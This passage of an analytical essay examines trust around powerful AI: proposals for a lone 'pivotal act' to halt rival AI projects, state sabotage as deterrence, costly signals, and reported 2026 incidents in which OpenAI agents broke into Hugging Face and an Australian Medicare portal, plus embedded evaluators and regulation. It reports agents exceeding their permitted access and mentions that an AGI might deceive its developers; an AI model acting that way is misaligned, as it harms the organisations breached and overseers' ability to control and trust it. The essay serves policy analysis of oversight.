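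The model above gives some support to each side. If the coalition has probability q of ending the danger, the probability of survival without a pivotal act becomes 1 − d + dq. A coalition as likely to succeed as the lone developer is the better choice at any positive r. A coalition less likely to succeed can still greatly lower the largest acceptable r. If the danger is 50%, a coalition with a 20% chance of success lowers it from 23% to about 8%. So a defender of pivotal acts has to believe either that coalitions have almost no chance of success or that the plan would frighten hardly anyone.

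Several defenders of acting alone think coalitions are nearly hopeless. One reader objected to Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, since most organisations weren't worried about extinction and nobody knew how to persuade the United Nations to care. In a comment addressing this kind of pessimism, Critch wrote that disasters involving powerful AI and cybersecurity or propaganda were becoming easier for everyone to imagine, so people who had given up on convincing some group should reconsider.

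The American public, at least, may now be easier to convince, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But a system in which China and the United States could switch off each other's computers is still a long way off.

### Whether people should discuss it

Bensinger also objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. He argued that if respectable people refuse to discuss them, nobody will have thought the subject through if humanity does need one, and someone may rush into a bad plan. He thought this mattered even if the chance of needing one was only 10%. He believed that many people already hid their real opinions for fear of the reaction.

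Critch wanted more care because he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that AGI developers should shut down their competitors by force, and many more who joked about it in a way that left outsiders unsure whether they meant it. Kulveit added that on the forums where this debate took place, people were more likely to dismiss gentle proposals as naive than to shun drastic ones.

Both concerns seem reasonable, and they conflict less than the argument suggests. An article on whether a pivotal act could ever be justified would worry a leading AI company's competitors a lot if the company's head wrote it, but not if a philosopher did. Even a joke from the company's head might worry them. Bensinger's norm works well for people who could never carry out such an act, but a developer with a real chance of doing so can't discuss it as a purely academic question.

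### Sabotage between states

Critch was mostly describing companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang considered states. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, by means that could range from covert interference to an open attack on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

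A rival has two reasons to attack: the leading state may be able to use its system to dictate terms to everyone, or it may lose control of the system, which could then endanger everyone. A promise to use the system kindly addresses only the first fear. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the rival would have to trust the leader's ability as well as its benevolence and integrity.

AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably would not work. A rival's AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch, and states have not agreed how much progress should trigger an attack. The attacker can't be confident of stopping the project either, because the developers may have copies of their work elsewhere.

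The last of these doubts can be added to the earlier comparison between accepting a holder and attacking it. There, with a possible gain of 10, a possible loss of 90 and an attack that cost 20 and always worked, the outsider did better to attack if its trust in the holder was below 70%. Suppose that the attack works with probability w, and that a failed attack costs 20 and leaves the outsider facing the same gain or loss as before. The outsider should then attack if

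100p − 90 < −20 / w

If the attack works half the time, the outsider should attack only when its trust is below 50%. If it works a quarter of the time, that threshold falls to 10%. Doubts about whether sabotage would work make an attack less likely, but they also make the threat of one a weaker deterrent, because a state that thinks its rivals can't stop it has more reason to try for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence also lets each side wait, because a state that can retaliate after an attack doesn't need to strike first. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's system is ready, and may act on bad information. Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can reply that an uncertain threat still deters, and that states could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on what would count as a bid for dominance. That seems sensible, but two states that could verify such an agreement would already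 have solved much of the problem.

A threat of sabotage also raises a problem of trust. Sabotage deters a rival only if the rival can trace it, because otherwise the rival may blame a technical fault. But governments usually want to deny sabotage, and a traceable attack gives the victim a grievance of the kind that Iran's rulers still use. A state that relied on sabotage to stop a rival from acting alone would also be acting alone, perhaps repeatedly.

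### How far covert operations are a guide

The largest difference from the Cold War cases is scale. The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan took place in one city, but distrust spread to other vaccines and to districts hundreds of kilometres away. A pivotal act would directly affect every country with a serious AI project, as well as hospitals and businesses elsewhere that used those projects' systems. It would leave no large group of satisfied bystanders like the French and Italian voters whose parties the CIA had supported.

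On the other hand, if the danger was real, everyone would benefit, which was not true of the coup in Iran. Gratitude might then replace much of the resentment. But people could not see what they had escaped. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI would have caused a catastrophe would have no reason to change that figure when none happened after the act, because none would have happened if the danger had been imaginary either. In Myrick's experiments, Americans readily excused secret operations that succeeded, but the participants had read that the operation worked.

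The act would also be harder to undo. Pakistani districts began to recover within about two years, when, as far as anyone could tell, the CIA had stopped posing as a vaccinator. An actor that had stopped all AI projects would have to interfere again, or stay ready to, to prevent new ones. Bensinger suggested a less destructive act, in which the actor monitors AI progress around the world and intervenes only where necessary. This would do less immediate damage, but foreigners would live under surveillance indefinitely. Other countries still worried about the equipment for degrading GPS after it had gone unused for nearly seven years, and GPS did far less than this kind of monitoring and intervention would.

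The actor would almost certainly be exposed, because developers would notice at once that their projects had stopped, and only a few organisations could be responsible. Denial would help little, since denials work mainly by creating doubt about who did it.

If a firm or state hid its plan to act alone, the first thing the public would learn about it is that it had deceived them. It could instead announce beforehand what it would do and under what conditions. It would then avoid lying and damaging its reputation for integrity, but competitors would know exactly what to prepare for, and sabotage would be more likely.

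In most of these respects, acting alone with decisive AI seems likely to cause more distrust than covert operations did. But covert operations are a poor guide to the consequences of that distrust, because in every historical case the people who lost trust could do something about it.

### An actor that nobody can resist

Like Hardin's gunman, an actor with a complete lead in AI could make the consequences of refusal so severe that others would comply without trusting it.

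Until its AI is decisive, a company needs staff, chips, electricity and a government that leaves it alone. The order that made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the US government could still control even a leading American company in June 2026. A government would have more time and protection, but its officials, engineers and suppliers could still refuse to help, and a rival could attack. One reader of Critch's post described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which an actor with unlimited technical ability would need no political skill. The reader didn't think anyone would have unlimited technical ability.

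The actor could also be wrong about its own strength. If it believes that nobody can resist and a nuclear-armed state disagrees, it would benefit greatly from being trusted. Members of the organisation would still have to trust one another and the AI system. Critch notes that an AGI might deceive its developers, in which case the pivotal act would hand power to a system whose real aims nobody knew.

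If the actor became too powerful to resist, it could stop other projects without anyone's consent. It might still want things that are hard to get by force, such as honest reports of what scientists are working on, though it could perhaps use AI to get those too. So trust matters most in the years before a pivotal act and could matter very little afterwards. Outsiders would then lose most of their influence at the moment they need it.

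### The right to act

None of this settles whether the actor would have the right to do it. Bensinger compared the situation to a burning building, where firefighters put out the fire and ask for everyone's views later. He applied the comparison only to preventing something from killing everyone soon, not to curing cancer or ending hunger.

The example of a fire brigade is a good argument for acting without a vote in an emergency. But a fire brigade gets its powers from a law that the community passed before the fire, anyone can see the flames, and the brigade leaves once the fire is out. A company that stopped the world's AI projects would have given itself the power to do so, because of a danger that many experts dispute. A vote in Congress would help only a little, because Congress does not represent people in Brazil or Japan, as Buchanan and Keohane's argument about democratic consent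 implies.

People often conflate the objection that a pivotal act is illegitimate with the prediction that other people will notice and be angry. Critch at first wrote of supporting "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader complained that the word blurred these claims. The reader thought the prediction was very important, but separate from the question of legitimacy. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors", which also makes clearer what he thinks a pivotal act lacks.

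The right to stop an immediate danger would not include the right to decide what comes next. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has urged anyone with decisive AI to end the danger and then let humanity as a whole choose its own course. The actor would have to observe this limit voluntarily, since by assumption nobody could enforce it.

The conditions that make a fire brigade's power acceptable could also apply to AI. Many countries could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, who may respond and when that power ends, and could check afterwards whether the danger was real. A firm or state that accepted those terms would have a much better claim to act, though it would no longer be acting alone.

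## How AI firms and governments try to earn trust

Outsiders might believe that a firm or state meant to keep its word if it let other countries decide in advance when it could use its AI, partly because it would be giving up a lot. In most of their actual offers, AI firms and governments give up less. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has a theory of when such offers should reassure outsiders.

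### Costly signals

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models states that could gain by cooperating but fear that the other side is untrustworthy. One state can reassure another through a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. Kydd found that this works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

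*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted those tanks, but one who only meant to defend his country could manage without them.

A measure is convincing evidence of restraint if only a restrained holder of powerful AI would find it worthwhile, so a high cost alone isn't enough. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained holder and 15 to an opportunist, who can also exploit the trust. If a measure costs either of them 12, only the opportunist will adopt it. If it costs the restrained holder 5 and the opportunist 20, only the restrained holder will.

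OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for cases in which its models misbehaved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The spending is weak evidence of the company's motives, because a rich company that only wanted to appear trustworthy could afford it too. Telling the victims what the search finds is stronger evidence, because such a company would be less willing to risk the lawsuits and official inquiries that could follow.

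A measure rarely separates the two types perfectly. Suppose 60% of restrained holders would adopt a measure and 15% of opportunists would. An outsider who sees a holder adopt it should quadruple the odds they give to that holder being restrained, which would raise their confidence from 50% to 80%. If every holder would adopt the measure, their confidence should stay at 50%.

### How long OpenAI took to tell people

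Twice in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI had to decide what to disclose.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI disclosed it | 21 July, publicly | 10 September, to the agency |
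| Delay after the intrusion | About 8 days | 83 days |
| Delay after OpenAI knew | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| Who investigated, besides OpenAI | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, all working with OpenAI | Australian government agencies |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials and found that they were already invalid. OpenAI (2026) then published a notice, which it updated as it learned more.

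Fuller accounts came on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from the independent research groups METR and Redwood. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report also showed that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

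OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Yet CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the agents' behaviour emerged in May, more than two months before the break-in. The outside analysis therefore didn't cover the weeks when OpenAI overlooked the warnings. For those weeks, readers have mainly the company's own account, which, to its credit, is unflattering.

The Medicare portal holds statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, learned of the intrusion from an email that OpenAI sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using documents that the government tabled on 23 November at a senator's request. The government was responsible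 for some of the delay. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nothing for nine days.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, still called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the company's response "was not good enough" and said it had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

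That last admission makes the Medicare disclosure more informative about OpenAI's motives. Suppose a firm loses 10 by admitting an incident and 40 if it is caught hiding one. If it cares only about its own losses, it will admit the incident when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to disclose its role. It seems to have had less reason to tell Services Australia, so its late email may be better evidence of integrity than its prompt notice in July. But OpenAI's security team had a written record of the Medicare incident by the time it sent that email, and a leak so soon after the Hugging Face scandal would have been disastrous, so the company may have thought discovery more likely than Kwon's answer implies.

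Australians had good reason to be angry about the delay. But if a firm that discloses an incident suffers as much as one that hides it, other firms have less reason to disclose theirs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and that California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 cases of "loss of control".

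OpenAI seems to have become faster at disclosing breaches. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* ("OpenAI apologises"), a Polish report that draws on the BBC, says Kwon told the hearing that the company had notified New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations in tests going back to April. It told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar intrusions into Australian government systems, a claim the committee could not easily check.

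### Promises that a firm can take back

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. An opportunistic firm can easily promise to pause, because the promise requires almost no sacrifice until the firm has to keep it. Few such firms would actually pause and lose customers to a rival, so a pause would be much stronger evidence that a firm can be trusted.

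Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change. If only the most careful developer stops, the careless ones catch up. Bensinger had the same worry about slowing that developer down. Announcing a new policy is also more honest than quietly breaking the old one. But the change showed outsiders that Anthropic could drop a safety commitment when competition made it hard to keep, which is when they would most need the company to keep it, and that gives them reason to doubt its later promises too.

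The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

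Signing was a weak signal by Kydd's test. Companies with very different reputations for caution all signed, and refusing would have offended a president who could help or hurt a firm's business. The accord could become more informative if the companies have to take specific steps by set dates. American officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

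An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards for the audit. The companies also hire their own auditors. None of these deadlines had passed by early December.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies' most promising offer of 2026 was to let outsiders work inside them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

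Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, was hoping to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

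A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work there and would publish its assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

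| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, with exceptions such as customer data and model architecture | Selected models, data and records needed to assess four claims |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | Freely with pre-approved employees. If others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
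| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can remove information in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other assessors also have narrow tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

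Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". He knew the work well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a grievance, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other employees working on safety.

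OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

The width of the access matters a lot for Kydd's test. Suppose that an opportunist has something to hide. It gains 10 if evaluators miss it and loses 20 if they find it, which they do with probability w. It will invite them in if

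10(1 − w) − 20w > 0

which is true whenever w is below one third. If evaluators with broad access have a 70% chance of finding the problem, only a restrained firm should invite them. If the firm can narrow their access until that chance is 20%, an opportunist will invite them too, and the invitation no longer says anything about the firm.

Anthropic's terms look closer to the first case, but w may not be very high there either. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Krell also thought it a real step forward, and mainly wanted the number of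 evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

Wider access could also make the evidence worse. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill argued that transparency ends secrecy but not deception. People who know that others will read what they write may become less candid, which gives everyone less reason to trust them. If evaluators could read every message on Slack, a worried engineer might raise her concern over lunch instead. This is a fair argument for letting employees have some private conversations, but not for requiring an engineer who wants to speak to an evaluator to let the company know.

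### Laws and regulators

A firm that submits to an audit because the law requires it reveals nothing about its motives, since an opportunistic firm would have to submit too. The law can still make trust more reasonable by reducing how much outsiders stand to lose, and the audit's findings are still informative.

Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, but the European Union goes further. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator embedded in a company can complain publicly if its access is too narrow, whereas the Commission can fine the company for withholding information.

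Australia is moving in the same direction because of the Medicare incident. A parliamentary committee recommended independent audits by experts who would have access to the companies' systems and report risks to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of its rapid review, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports. It plans to make companies report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and to let a new regulator evaluate models and impose penalties. These measures were not yet law in December 2026, and the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

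A duty to report would change the calculation that OpenAI faced in August. If a fine raised the loss to a firm caught hiding an incident from 40 to 200, a selfish firm would report the incident whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%, rather than 25%. The regulator would still have to discover some hidden incidents, or firms would learn that the chance of discovery was below 5%.

Australia's plan would also give a foreign public a regulator that answers to an elected parliament in the country where the damage occurred, which most measures don't. The American accord makes companies answerable, if at all, to their boards and the White House. An Australian regulator may still struggle to learn what happens in an American data centre, but it could penalise a company that wants to keep doing business in Australia.

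OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is only modest evidence of good faith, because a company could also support such rules out of self-interest. Large companies can afford compliance departments more easily than small rivals can, so some rules give them an advantage. Both companies had also just admitted to incidents, and opposing the rule then would have looked very bad.

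### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have even less reason to trust each other's word than customers have to trust a company's. In late September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, which the White House called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. Before President Trump travelled to Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, they were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

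After the meeting, Bessent told an interviewer that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement. Even a written agreement would be hard to check, because a missile launched on a machine's recommendation looks much like one that an officer chose to launch. Making the agreement would have been no harder for a state that planned to break it.

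*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) shows how a state can sometimes reassure another merely by keeping up a cooperative public line. A state with hostile plans has to hide them, which has drawbacks of its own. Most earlier theorists had dismissed such talk as uninformative. Beijing might reasonably take some comfort from American statements about restraint, because a government preparing to break its word would have to keep the preparations from Congress, the press and its own contractors. Washington should take less comfort from Chinese statements, because China's government can keep its preparations out of the news much more easily.

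The incident channel could become a credible signal of good intentions once a government uses it. A government that tells its main rival that one of its AI systems has escaped control reveals a weakness that an opportunist would rather hide. If the United States warned China about an accident that China had not noticed, the warning would be stronger evidence of American intentions than any joint statement. The warning would have to arrive much faster than the Medicare notification, which took 83 days to reach a friendly country's tip-off inbox.

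### What people say would reassure them

Americans strongly favour outside testing of AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Asked who should test AI systems for safety before their release, 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company; people could apparently choose more than one. Asked who should write the rules, 54% said the government and 53% said companies working together, but only 16% would let each company write its own.

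Verasight polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It found that 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The four published answers on disclosure, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so the question seems to have had no "no opinion" option. The questions also mentioned no drawback, such as a delay to a useful product.

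The same survey shows that results can be very different when people can say they don't know. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, apparently in connection with the government's order to suspend Fable 5. While 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Nearly everyone supports safety reviews in principle, but most people have no view about who was right in this dispute.

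Many people are also suspicious of regulation that the industry proposes. In the Verasight survey, 43% said such proposals mainly serve the companies, 9% said they mainly protect the public, 15% said they do both equally, and 33% weren't sure. People apparently discount a company's support for a rule if the company may profit from it, which is close to Kydd's reasoning.

The White House Accord doesn't seem to have ended demand for compulsory rules. About a week after the signing, pollsters began asking 1,000 likely Georgia voters whether the government should do more to regulate AI or companies should regulate themselves. Nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more, including 61% of Republicans, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. Few of them may have heard of the accord, and without an earlier poll we can't tell whether it changed voters' views.

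Surveys of this kind record what people think would reassure them. Experiments come closer to showing what does, though the most relevant ones concern states rather than AI. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong evidence that signals affect people in the direction the model predicts. But *Price of Peace* (2020), which used two survey experiments on Americans' views of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, found that costly signals drove opinions further apart, because the people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least.

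Embedded evaluators could have the same effect. Someone who already thinks well of Anthropic may see METR's presence as proof of good faith, while someone who distrusts all AI companies may just see six more people who are friendly with one of them. To earn the second person's trust, the companies probably have to offer more than a report. The local board that raised trust in Slovic's study could shut the nuclear plant down, but none of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI has announced that it has a similar power. In the Verasight survey, 80% of Americans wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

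### Winning trust without deserving it

A measure can also earn more trust than it justifies. People who hear that independent experts are working inside an AI company may assume that those experts would notice anything alarming, even if their contract covers only a single training run.

Say that someone is 50% confident in a company and then reads that evaluators found nothing wrong. If the evaluators would have caught an opportunist 70% of the time, confidence should rise to

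0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 77%

If the evaluators would have caught a problem only 20% of the time, a reader's trust should rise to just 56%. A reader who mistakes a narrow review for a broad one therefore trusts the company 21 percentage points more than the review justifies. This can happen without the company lying, if it lets people misunderstand what the evaluators did.

People have been confused before about whether METR was an auditor. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its new role at Anthropic is much closer to auditing, which will make the limits of its work harder for outsiders to see. METR has also grown, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This funding makes it less dependent on the companies,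 but it still can't do this work unless they give it access.

Evaluators can reduce the danger by publishing what they could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

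These safeguards help only people who read beyond the headline, and few will read a 91-page analysis of AI agents' behaviour. Most people will rely on journalists and critics to tell them whether an evaluation was thorough. The reaction to OpenAI's announcement suggests that relying on them can work, since within days the public could read that the assessors had no access to Slack. But this depended on specialists who knew what to ask for, and on the company having made a promise in September that was specific enough for them to hold it to.
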